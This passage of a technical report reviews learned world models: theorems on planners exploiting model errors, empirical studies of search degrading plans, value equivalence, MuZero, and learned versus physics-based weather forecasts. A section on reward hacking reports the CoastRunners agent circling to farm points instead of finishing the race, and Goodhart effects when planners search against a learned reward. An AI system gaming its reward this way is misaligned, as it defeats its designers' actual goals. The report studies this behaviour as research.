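The theorem excludes two kinds of model. A *trivial* model gives every policy the same value, as the Doom network nearly did at its lowest temperature. An *equivalent* model ranks all policies in the same order as the true dynamics.

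The proof treats a policy as a list of adjustable numbers, the probabilities of taking each action in each state. The gradient of J is the small change to these numbers that raises J fastest. If the gradients of J and J′ point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises J and lowers J′. The proof compares the policy after a step in that direction with the policy after a step in the opposite direction. The first is truly better but scores lower under the model, so the two policies form an exploitable pair.

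Suppose that raising one probability increases both the true value J and the model's value J′ by 1 per unit, and that raising another increases J by 0.5 per unit and J′ by 0.6. Lowering the first probability by 0.0055 and raising the second by 0.01 then reduces J by 0.0005 and increases J′ by 0.0005. Even a small disagreement between the gradients therefore produces a reversal, though a tiny one here.

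A model avoids every reversal only if the two gradients point the same way at every policy. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that a model meeting this condition is equivalent. This is the difficult step, because the gradients might agree in one region and disagree in another. The proof uses the fact that J is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. If a relation between such functions holds throughout a small region, it must hold everywhere.

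It follows that any non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of models is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small variations of it. The set of nearly deterministic policies qualifies. So does the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, so a designer cannot rule out exploitability by considering only good policies. This theorem applies to any dynamics error, whether structural or due to limited data, though reversals caused by structural error may remain however much data the agent collects.

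The theorem has narrower implications for planning than its title suggests. It applies only when there are finitely many states and actions and the agent observes the full state, so it does not yet cover most robots. A planner also won't necessarily find a reversal when one exists. The same policy can be best under both the model and the true dynamics, while the reversal affects only two others that the planner would never choose.

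### Wrong dynamics and wrong rewards

In *reward hacking*, the agent's reward is a poor stand-in for what its designers want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, recounts an experiment with the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets. It did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

The boat really earned those points, while an agent that exploits a wrong model does not receive the reward it predicted. If the agent can observe its reward, executing the plan will therefore expose the model's mistake, but observing the reward does not expose reward hacking.

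Searching harder can also make reward hacking worse. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports that when planners searched harder against a reward learned from preferences, the true return fell on all but one task. When they used the true reward, searching harder maintained or improved the return on all but one task.

Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in 2022 as a reversed ranking under two reward functions, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues apply the same definition to two sets of dynamics. Their theorem covers both reward hacking and model exploitation. They also show that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking by constructing a suitable second reward, but reward hacking cannot always be rewritten as model exploitation. For example, if one reward function gives reward only for action 1 and another only for action 2, whatever the state, the two favor opposite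 actions. No error in the dynamics could reproduce that difference, because the next state does not affect the reward.

The two problems also differ when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, apart from some degenerate cases, there is always a non-trivial reward function whose ranking of the policies differs from the true one without reversing any part of it, for example by treating two policies as equal when one is better. No such general guarantee exists for dynamics. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a counterexample with three policies. One earns a reward of 1 at every step whatever the dynamics, another always earns 0, and the third always falls in between. Every model ranks the three in the same order, so no model can give a ranking that differs from the true one but is still safe.

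Nothing can go wrong in that example, though, so a planner choosing from a list can be safe even without the guarantee. If no two plans on the list have exactly the same true value, a sufficiently accurate model will rank them all correctly. That accuracy may be unattainable with hundreds of similar plans, and the paper does not establish which finite sets are safe.

### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals hardly matter in practice, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also give a relaxed definition. A model is *ε-exploitable* if there are two policies such that one is better by more than ε under the true dynamics and the other is better by more than ε under the model. They then ask how far ahead an agent can plan without risking such a reversal.

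Their answer starts from Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma, again with rewards between 0 and 1 and a largest one-step error of δ in total variation. In terms of the effective horizon h, it limits the error in any policy's value to

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

For a reversal of more than ε on both sides, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. This is impossible as long as B is at most ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

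H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))/2

When ε is 1, the most the agent can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 33 steps for δ = 0.001, so cutting the error tenfold only triples the horizon. An effective horizon of 100 would require a δ of about 0.0001. Even within the safe horizon, the agent can lose up to 2ε, because the definition does not count reversals in which the model's mistaken preference is small.

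Any longer horizon is unsafe in some cases. In the worst case, one action keeps the agent in a rewarding state, another has a probability δ of ending all future reward, and the model swaps their effects. Other errors may do much less harm. In two small examples from the paper, with an effective horizon of 10, δ was 0.81 and 0.64, so the theorem's upper bounds on reversals were 8.79 and 8.52. The largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, so the model with the larger error had the smaller reversal.

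### Do planners find the mistakes?

*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) measures how much a planner loses when it uses a small learned model to choose among 256 candidate plans. The task, Push-T, is to push a T-shaped block onto a target in a simulator. Pandya trained two versions of the model, 15 times each. One learned only from 206 recorded demonstrations. The other also learned from short "branches", in which the simulator restarted from a recorded state and ran randomly altered actions.

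At 1,911 states, both versions scored the same 256 plans, and the simulator supplied each plan's true cost, measured roughly in pixels. The table also gives the results when the agent controlled the block. Coverage is the largest share of the target that the block covered during an attempt.

| | Demonstrations only | With branches |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of predicted and true cost | 0.49 | 0.80 |
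| True cost of the chosen plan, above the best available | 7.56 | 2.77 |
| True cost of the chosen plan, above its predicted cost | 5.93 | 2.27 |
| Coverage with planning | 43.8% | 78.4% |
| Coverage with the learned policy and no planning | 72.1% | 71.4% |

When the model was trained on demonstrations alone, planning with it made the agent perform much worse than acting without search. Training on the branches as well removed almost two-thirds of the loss from choosing the wrong plan. Much of the harmful error was therefore probably not structural, since different training data reduced it in the same network. The network's error on recorded actions did not rise noticeably, so the branches had not just moved the error to those actions.

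The better model's predictions were still too optimistic. It predicted that its chosen plans would make 10.9 pixels of progress, but they made 1.2 in the simulator. To measure how much the learned scoring contributed to the failures, Pandya used the simulator to score the plans while still using the learned model to propose them. Coverage rose by 12.2 percentage points. Using exact states for the proposals while keeping the learned scoring brought no detectable gain. Some failures had other causes, since a planner that began each search from its previous plan reached only 49.4% coverage even with exact dynamics.

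These results show that the planner chose badly, but random ranking errors could also explain that, and a bias shared by all the candidates could explain part of the optimism. A stronger test is to follow the same search as it proceeds. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using a planner that repeatedly adjusts the actions along the gradient of the predicted cost. In tests from 720 states, the true error at the end of the plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0 during the first ten adjustments, but was 23.4 after 90. Meanwhile, the model's underestimate of that error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

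This pattern arises because the planner follows the gradient of the predicted cost, which equals the true cost minus the model's underestimate. Each adjustment therefore partly lowers the true cost and partly increases the underestimate. Once the easy improvements are gone, the planner can still lower the predicted cost by finding plans whose cost the model underestimates more. Liu and colleagues also found that the model underestimated the error of recorded action sequences by only 1.9 on average and ranked them usefully, with a correlation of 0.41. For plans produced by the gradient search, the underestimate was 17.4 and the correlation was −0.03. Some of the drop in correlation may have occurred because finished searches produce plans of similar quality, which are harder to rank.

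Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested how often planners exploit a model's errors. One of their two planners draws 300 random plans, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new plans around those, and repeats the process for 30 rounds. They executed its current plan after every round. On Wall, a task where the agent must pass through a door, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them.

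A much smaller experiment in Chen's *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) had a similar result. Giving one planning decision 4, 8 or 12 updates led to 9, 8 and 7 successes out of 16, respectively, but every change occurred in a single scene.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) gives evidence against a simple version of the view. Every planner in its navigation experiments overestimated its return by about 2, and there was no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimiser to random sampling increased the overestimate. The paper attributes the optimism to the agent's learned estimate of later rewards, which is deliberately biased upward. An optimistic plan therefore does not prove that the planner found a mistake in the dynamics.

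When planners do find a model's mistakes, they can do so with actions that are familiar from training. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains how a search can drive a model into states that were rare or absent in its training data. But in one of Tian and colleagues' tasks, moving a cube with a robot arm, only 3% of the planned actions fell outside the range of the training data. When every action was restricted to that range, the share of lost problems stayed at 16%. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

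On Wall, they traced the failures to faulty data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, and the model had learned both. After they trained the model further on corrected positions, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%, and the success rate rose from 39% to 82%. The error was therefore not structural, though more data with the same fault would not have removed it.

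Frequent observation helps more on some tasks than on others. With the cube, replanning raised the success rate only from 64% to 70%, possibly because each new search can exploit the model's errors again. On Wall, the agent solved 88% of the problems by its second plan, but the standard procedure there also stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans begin to deteriorate.

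## The view that only decision-relevant errors matter

A planner can exploit a model's error only if the error changes the plans' scores. According to the fourth view, errors that never affect a decision are harmless, however large they are. For example, a robot catching a block may choose the same actions with a model that cannot represent a television flickering in the background as it would with the true dynamics.

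### When a wrong model gives the right values

Many planners evaluate a policy with a calculation called the *Bellman update*. It starts from any function v that gives each state a number, and replaces that number with the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted number of the state that follows:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

Here the policy π chooses the action a, and the dynamics determine the next state s′. Repeating the update turns any starting function into the value of π. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model *value equivalent* to the true dynamics, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

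T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

where T̃_π is the same update calculated with the model.

Suppose a push sends a block to a spot worth 0 or a spot worth 10, with equal probability, and the model predicts that the block always stops at a third spot worth 5. The model never predicts the right spot, so its error in total variation is 1, the largest possible, and the simulation lemma gives no useful guarantee. But the expected value of the push is 5 under both the real dynamics and the model. If the model also has the right rewards, its Bellman update matches the true one, and a planner will correctly prefer this push to an alternative worth 4.

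The equivalence holds only for the chosen functions. If a new task made the third spot worth 8 and left the others unchanged, the model would overrate the push by 3. Each added function therefore rules out some models. With 100 states and four actions, a model of the dynamics has 39,600 free probabilities. If the model must be equivalent for the four policies that each repeat a single action, a bound proved by Grimm and colleagues implies that ten independent functions leave at most 36,000 dimensions of freedom, and 100 leave only the true dynamics.

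A weaker condition than this is enough for perfect decisions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, require only that each policy in a chosen set has the same value under the model as in reality. They prove that if this holds for every *deterministic* policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state, then the model's best policy is also the best in reality. In a gridworld with four rooms, one of their models often moved the agent diagonally, which the real rules forbid, but still gave every policy its correct value.

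Nobody can check this condition directly in a large problem. With 100 states and four actions, there are already about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies. Leaving even one unchecked can break the guarantee, because it might be the only optimal policy and the model could assign it any value.

### Objective mismatch

Engineers usually fit a model by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the parameters that make the recorded transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues prove that this method can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one. The fit is a compromise across all the transitions, including those that don't affect the values. In their experiments on small tasks with limits on model complexity, models fitted for value equivalence generally led to better policies than those fitted by maximum likelihood, especially when the limits were tight.

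Training for value equivalence changes θ*, the parameters that the fit would reach with unlimited data. This can move structural error to predictions that do not affect the chosen values, but it does not remove the error.

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues introduced the term *objective mismatch* for the gap between the measure used to train a model and the performance its designers want. They compared likelihood and reward for 1,000 models of cart-pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn more reward, but likelihood on data from the whole range of states showed no clear relation to reward.

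They also searched for a model that predicts accurately but controls badly. They started with a cart-pole model that achieved a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Ordinary training may rarely produce such a model, but a high likelihood does not rule one out.

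As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to transitions near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Training only on points very close to that trajectory made control worse, because the model failed when the cart strayed from it. These experiments did not separate structural error from the rest of the dynamics error. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys later remedies and reports that predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the resulting actions.

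### A gridworld where relevance is known

*Not All Errors Matter* tests the view by changing which variables a model gets wrong while keeping its total error nearly fixed. An agent on an 8×8 grid must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Six of the twelve state variables affect the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. The other six are a fixed colour bit, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two objects that move at random.

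The study tested all 55 models with the same type of planner. In the main experiment, the planner tried all 256 sequences of four moves in the model, scored the predicted outcomes with the exact optimal values and replanned after every move. Forty-eight of the models used the true rule plus random noise, which the experimenters set separately for relevant and irrelevant variables. The other seven were neural networks trained on recorded transitions.

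Total error is the squared error averaged over all twelve variables and ten predicted steps. *Decision-relevant prediction error* replaces the plain average over variables with a weighted sum:

Σⱼ wⱼ (predicted value of variable j − true value)²

The weight wⱼ measures how much the optimal value changes, on average, when variable j alone changes. The irrelevant variables have zero weight, and the agent's own position accounts for half of the total.

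Across the 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with planning success, and decision-relevant error one of −0.84. (A correlation of −1 would mean that success always fell as error rose.) Four of the noise models show why:

| Noise added to the true rule | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| On irrelevant variables | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
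| Mostly on relevant variables | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |
| On irrelevant variables, four times as large | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |

The second and third models differ by less than 1% in total error but by 60 percentage points in success rate. The last model has about twelve times the total error of the third but plans as well as the noiseless model.

Small errors in relevant variables were also harmless. The planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell, so an error matters only if it moves the prediction into another cell. Noise of 0.1 cells per step grows to about 0.2 cells over a four-step plan, which is rarely enough to change the cell, and success stayed at 97%. Noise of 0.35 cells per step grows to about 0.7 cells, which often changes it.

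Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version, the colour bit determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard that ended the episode. One model had noise on the colour bit (total error 0.310), and the other had similar noise on the flipping bit (0.333). Both succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new one, the colour-bit model fell to 82% despite its lower total error, because it sometimes misidentified the hazard as the goal, while the other stayed at 97%. The paper describes this as a reversal of the rankings, although the two models had tied on success rate in the original task.

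Part of the main result follows from the design, as the paper acknowledges. The planner never uses the irrelevant variables, so errors in them cannot affect its choices. The noise is also an artificial form of dynamics error, so the experiment does not show whether structural error behaves differently from estimation error.

### Who knows what is relevant?

The weights in the gridworld come from the exact optimal values, which the experimenters calculated from the true dynamics. An agent with that information would already have solved most of its planning problem. In a smaller set of 24 noise models, knowing only which variables matter worked just as well, but even that may be hard to find out.

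When the experimenters estimated the weights from a learned model, 39% to 42% of the weight went to irrelevant variables. The resulting measure correlated with success at −0.24, no better than total error. Wrongly counting the colour bit as relevant weakened the correlation for the 48 noise models from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out three of the six relevant variables made no difference, but only because these models had noise of the same size on all six. A learned model could be accurate on the variables kept and badly wrong on those left out.

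Average error can also hide a rare event that decides the outcome. One network learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for "has the key", below the 0.5 needed to open the door. Every plan through the door therefore appeared to fail, and the agent never succeeded. Yet the network's average error on this variable was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network that was trained on more balanced data and planned competently. The failure therefore probably came from a gap in the data, not from structural error.

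Neither measure ranked the seven learned networks reliably. Both had a correlation of +0.43 with success, which is the wrong sign for an error measure but means little with so few networks. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error, 0.011, was trained without the irrelevant variables and succeeded only 4% of the time, because its rollouts drifted into states unlike its training data. *Not All Errors Matter* therefore gives strong evidence that total error can mislead, but much weaker evidence that decision-relevant error can replace it for models trained in the usual way.

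An error can also be irrelevant for some actions and decisive for others. Pandya's two models of the T-shaped block were about equally accurate on recorded actions, but on random actions the error for the block was 0.025 after training on demonstrations alone and 0.007 with the added branches. The planner had to compare actions that the demonstrators had not chosen, so errors on those actions mattered more.

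### MuZero

One way to avoid specifying the relevant variables is to train the model directly on quantities that the planner uses, as DeepMind's MuZero does. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes a model with three parts. A representation function turns observations, such as the Go board, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function estimates the value of each hidden state and the probability of choosing each action there. MuZero uses these predictions to search a tree of possible futures before every move.

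In training, the model starts from a recorded observation and runs forward five steps, using the actions that the agent actually took. The loss, apart from a small term that discourages large parameters, is

Σₖ (reward errorₖ + value errorₖ + policy errorₖ)

where k counts the model's steps. The target for the reward is what the agent received. The target for the value is the final result in board games. In Atari video games, it is the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what would follow. The target for the policy is the share of the search that went to each action. No term compares the hidden state with the real state or asks the model to reproduce the next screen.

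MuZero matched its predecessor, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. In Go, its learned model performed as well as AlphaZero's perfect one even with ten seconds of search per move, about 100 times as long as in training. On Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate than in Go.

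These results show that a model trained only on rewards, values and policies can support excellent play, but they do not prove it is value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss also reduces an upper bound on the model's error in the value of one policy, the one that gathers the data. But their guarantee of optimal planning requires the model to give correct values for all deterministic policies. When they added the values of past policies to the loss, the median score across 57 Atari games improved slightly.

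### Can the model evaluate a very different plan?

If an agent's policy only ever pushes a block gently, a model could predict the value of that policy perfectly and still be completely wrong about hard pushes. But a planner is useful because it can compare the current policy with alternatives, such as pushing harder.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He et al., 2023) measured how far MuZero's learned models fall short of value equivalence. The researchers trained 30 agents on cart-pole, 30 on a lunar-landing task and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared each model's predicted rewards with those from the real environment. Even for the agent's own policy, the error grew steadily from close to zero over short horizons up to the five or ten steps used in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that supplied their data.

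The error was larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the same agent's later policies on cart-pole and lunar landing. This limits planning because the search cannot find a better policy if the model's predictions do not show that it is better. The effect was less clear in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps.

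He and colleagues then tested planning, replacing the learned value estimates in the search with random rollouts inside the model to isolate the model's contribution. When they also removed the learned policy that normally guides the search, planning with the learned model worked to some extent on cart-pole but failed completely on lunar landing and Breakout. With the policy guiding the search, planning outperformed the policy alone on cart-pole and lunar landing, though by much less than planning with the true dynamics did. It brought no improvement in Breakout.

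Besides saving computing time, the learned policy keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. This limits how far the planner can exploit the model's mistakes, but it also makes the search less likely to find a good plan that the agent has never tried.

This is compatible with MuZero's success at Go. MuZero's search used both the learned policy and the learned values, so it never relied on the model alone to evaluate arbitrary plans. MuZero also collects new data as its policy improves, which lets the model learn about each new policy. An agent that has to plan from a fixed set of recordings cannot collect this data.

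The experiments cover one algorithm and three deterministic environments, and they measure total error in predicted reward without isolating structural error. He et al. suggest that training a model to reconstruct its observations might help it generalise when data are scarce, because each observation carries more information than a reward and a value. This would use some of the model's capacity on details that may be irrelevant.

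### Recent decision-aware training

Even when the right quantities are known, minimising the loss can select the wrong model. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found this problem in a family of losses that includes MuZero's value loss. It occurs when the model is stochastic and training compares the value of one predicted state with the value of one real state.

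For example, suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the model has exactly the right probabilities, its prediction will differ from the real outcome by 10 half of the time, for an average squared error of 50. A wrong model that always predicts a state worth 4 has a squared error of 16 or 36, for an average of 26. Training therefore favours the wrong model over the true dynamics, although its expected value is 4 and the correct one is 5. More data would not help, because the loss penalises random predictions.

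Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several predictions from the model, estimating how much their values vary, and subtracting that variance from the loss. They recommend training the value function separately with a standard method, because even the corrected loss ensures only that values are right on average, not in each state.

They also prove that a deterministic model can give correct one-step values in a random environment, as in the example where the model always predicted the spot worth 5. This supports the view because a deterministic model of a random system has structural error by definition. In their experiments, however, models with random predictions performed better in some environments.

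Other methods train a model to distinguish the effects of different actions. Pandya cites two from 2026, AD-WM and Action–Consequence Alignment, and notes that AD-WM already measures how well a model ranks actions and how much its choices hurt performance. This is closer to what a planner needs than low average error, but designers must still decide which actions to compare and what counts as a good outcome.

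Those decisions may not remain valid. The thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that objective mismatch is often acceptable when an agent has a single task, but becomes critical to address when the environment changes. A model trained only on the values of the original gridworld task would not need to represent the colour bit. If the task then changed to the second version, the agent could not tell the goal from the hazard.

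## The view that more data and larger models will remove the error

A model trained only on the values that matter in one task can fail at the next. The fifth view holds that a large enough network with enough data will get nearly everything right, so designers would not have to choose what matters. Larger networks should reduce the structural error, and more data should reduce the estimation error.

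The argument is strongest where the alternative is a set of hand-written equations. A physics-based weather model calculates air motion on a grid and approximates anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single cloud, with a formula. A network can instead learn from past weather how clouds usually affect the larger flow.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* takes the argument furthest, claiming that architecture and computing power affect only how efficiently a system approaches the limit set by its data, not the limit itself. It proposes internet video as the main data source because it considers no other physical data diverse enough. The claim that data sets the limit is too strong as a general rule, because no variety of training examples would correct the network whose input omitted whether the block was on tile or carpet.

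### Learned weather models against physics

The best evidence for this view comes from weather forecasting. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early estimate that skilful data-driven forecasts would need about 10³⁰ years of data. Learned models now rival the best physics-based ones after training on about 40 years of data.

ECMWF has run a learned ensemble of 51 forecasts alongside its physics-based one since 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models, including for surface temperature. The physics-based ensemble was still better at predicting wind speed ten metres above the ground in ECMWF's checks against weather stations. ECMWF released the learned system's second version on 12 May 2026, and its single forecast also beat the physics-based model on waves and snow cover. The physics-based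 model has also improved. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the model's November 2024 upgrade brought the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2 (also known as FGN). They scored forecasts of air temperature over land throughout 2022, mainly with the CRPS, which compares the whole range of forecast values with the outcome. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's score by 25% and WeatherGen by 17%.

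WeatherNext 2's gain may not all come from better dynamics, even though all the forecasts started from ECMWF's analyses. A simple statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble's average and spread, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, gained 14%, more than half of WeatherNext 2's advantage, without changing the dynamics. The scores also measure total forecast error, so they do not show how much of the remaining error is structural.

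### An agent trained inside a learned game

Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent from the first section, provides the corresponding result for planning. Obtaining a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The model learned the effects of actions from a small amount of video with recorded actions, and most of its knowledge of the game from video without them. This supports the hope that internet video, which rarely includes recorded actions, can supply much of what a world model needs.

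The policy worked in the real game, unlike the early Doom controllers that learned to extinguish imaginary fireballs. But it obtained a diamond in only 0.7% of attempts, and that figure alone does not show whether the model or the policy caused the failures. The recordings and the test also came from the same game with the same rules, so the result shows how well a learned model can perform under familiar dynamics but leaves open how it would perform under new ones.

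### Record heat, cold and wind

Rare conditions are a harder test, and they contribute little to average scores. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected cases in which a location broke its heat, cold or wind record for the calendar month. They took the records from the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2017, the period on which most of the tested models were trained. Counting each grid cell and time separately, they found 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind in 2020.

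GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi are learned models that each give a single forecast. In tests over all weather in 2020, they were mostly better than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was better at nearly every forecast length. The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The three models also tended to fail on the same events.

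Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if each had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in its training data. Their use of "structural" is looser than this report's, because the test does not rule out a parameter setting that would have predicted the records.

Wessel and colleagues offer a different explanation. Engineers train such models to minimise squared error, so the models predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES predicts one possible outcome. A perfect forecast of the average is still too low, on average, on days that turn out extremely warm. Suppose a day's departure from normal temperature has a predictable part with variance 9 and an unpredictable part with variance 1, both normally distributed. A perfect forecast equals the predictable part. On days that turn out 10 degrees above normal, that part averages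 9 degrees, so the forecast is on average 1 degree too low. On days 15 degrees above normal, it is 1.5 degrees too low. Errors that grow with the margin therefore don't prove that the models have a ceiling.

This probably explains some of the gap, but it does not fit well with two of Zhang and colleagues' results. The gap was widest for short forecasts, when the unpredictable part should be smallest. They also looked at cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. Choosing cases this way should not penalise a forecast of the average. HRES was still more accurate, although this set of events was much smaller.

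### Newer models on record heat

Zhang and colleagues expected models that predict a whole range of outcomes to have similar trouble, since they learn from the same history. (The team is now testing such models, according to Physics World.) For heat, at least, Wessel and colleagues found that these models do better than physics:

| | Physics-based ensemble | The same, statistically corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
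|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in overall score, three days ahead | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in forecasting whether a record will fall, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Observed records for each one forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.97 |

The learned ensembles' average forecast missed record temperatures by 1.4 to 2.9 degrees, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, while the physics-based ensemble's average forecast missed them by 2.8 to 4.1 degrees. The corrected ensemble did about as well as the learned ones on this measure, but it forecast too many records.

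These results contradict the claim that learned models are generally worse at predicting unprecedented heat. They give weaker support to the idea that more data and larger networks removed the error. The newer models output a range instead of a single value, which is a change in model structure. They also differ from the older models in other ways, and nobody has isolated the effect of each change.

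The ranking also depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the analyses that HRES starts from, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 are in both. Measured against ERA5, the two learned ensembles performed about as well as the physics-based ensemble, better at some hours and worse at others. An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the reverse pattern when tested on 2020. It clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 and did worst of all against the HRES analyses.

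The two datasets differ most over mountains, where the HRES analyses contain temperature detail that ERA5 smooths away. A network trained on either dataset also learns its faults, and with more data from the same source it would learn those faults more precisely.

Weather station measurements provide a check because neither network trained on them directly, although both datasets draw on them. Against 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved forecasts of records by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days, and WeatherGen improved them by 7% and 16%. Still, 50–52% of station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based forecasts. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a station measures one point and a forecast describes a whole grid cell. The study covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues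 do not claim to have ruled out problems with extrapolation.

### Cyclones that are in the right place and too weak

Learned models have improved unevenly on tropical cyclones, which test several variables at once. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested each ensemble's forecasts of storm position and wind strength. For 41 storms in 2025, FGN's position forecasts scored better than the physics-based ensemble's about 90% of the time, and operational GenCast's 78% of the time. FGN was also better at placing the strongest winds within the storm.

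Both learned models tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The likely cause is their initial training on ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds. After further training on the HRES analyses, which have stronger winds, the learned models still produced storms with a range of strengths close to that in ERA5.

Data may not be the whole explanation. A third learned model, FourCastNet 3, had a smaller wind bias than GenCast for about the first six days, even though both had trained only on ERA5. But FourCastNet 3 was worse overall in the area around the storms.

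Learned models, at least older ones, also have trouble predicting unusual storm paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Results for single events are mixed. In a 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues note that learned models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

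### When more detail makes the forecast worse

The fifth view assumes that a model with fewer structural limits will also predict better. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a case where such a model predicted worse. They used a version of Lorenz 96, a standard chaotic test system, that has eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained networks with the same architecture on different amounts of detail, from the slow variables alone at long time steps to every variable at the shortest step.

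The networks trained only on the slow variables had structural error in the strict sense, because the missing fast variables affect the slow ones. They still forecast the slow variables well. Networks trained on all the variables had errors about seven times larger, although they reproduced the system's rapid growth of small errors much more accurately. In the slow-variable model, small errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system.

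Hassanzadeh and colleagues' explanation is that a coarse model learns the usual effect of the small scales without inheriting their fast-growing errors. They found the same pattern in the published Pangu-Weather networks, which come in four versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for 2.0. The one-hour network also has to run 24 times to cover a day, which gives its errors more chances to compound, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of detail. In Lorenz 96, though, the networks limited to slow variables kept their slow error growth even at the shortest time step.

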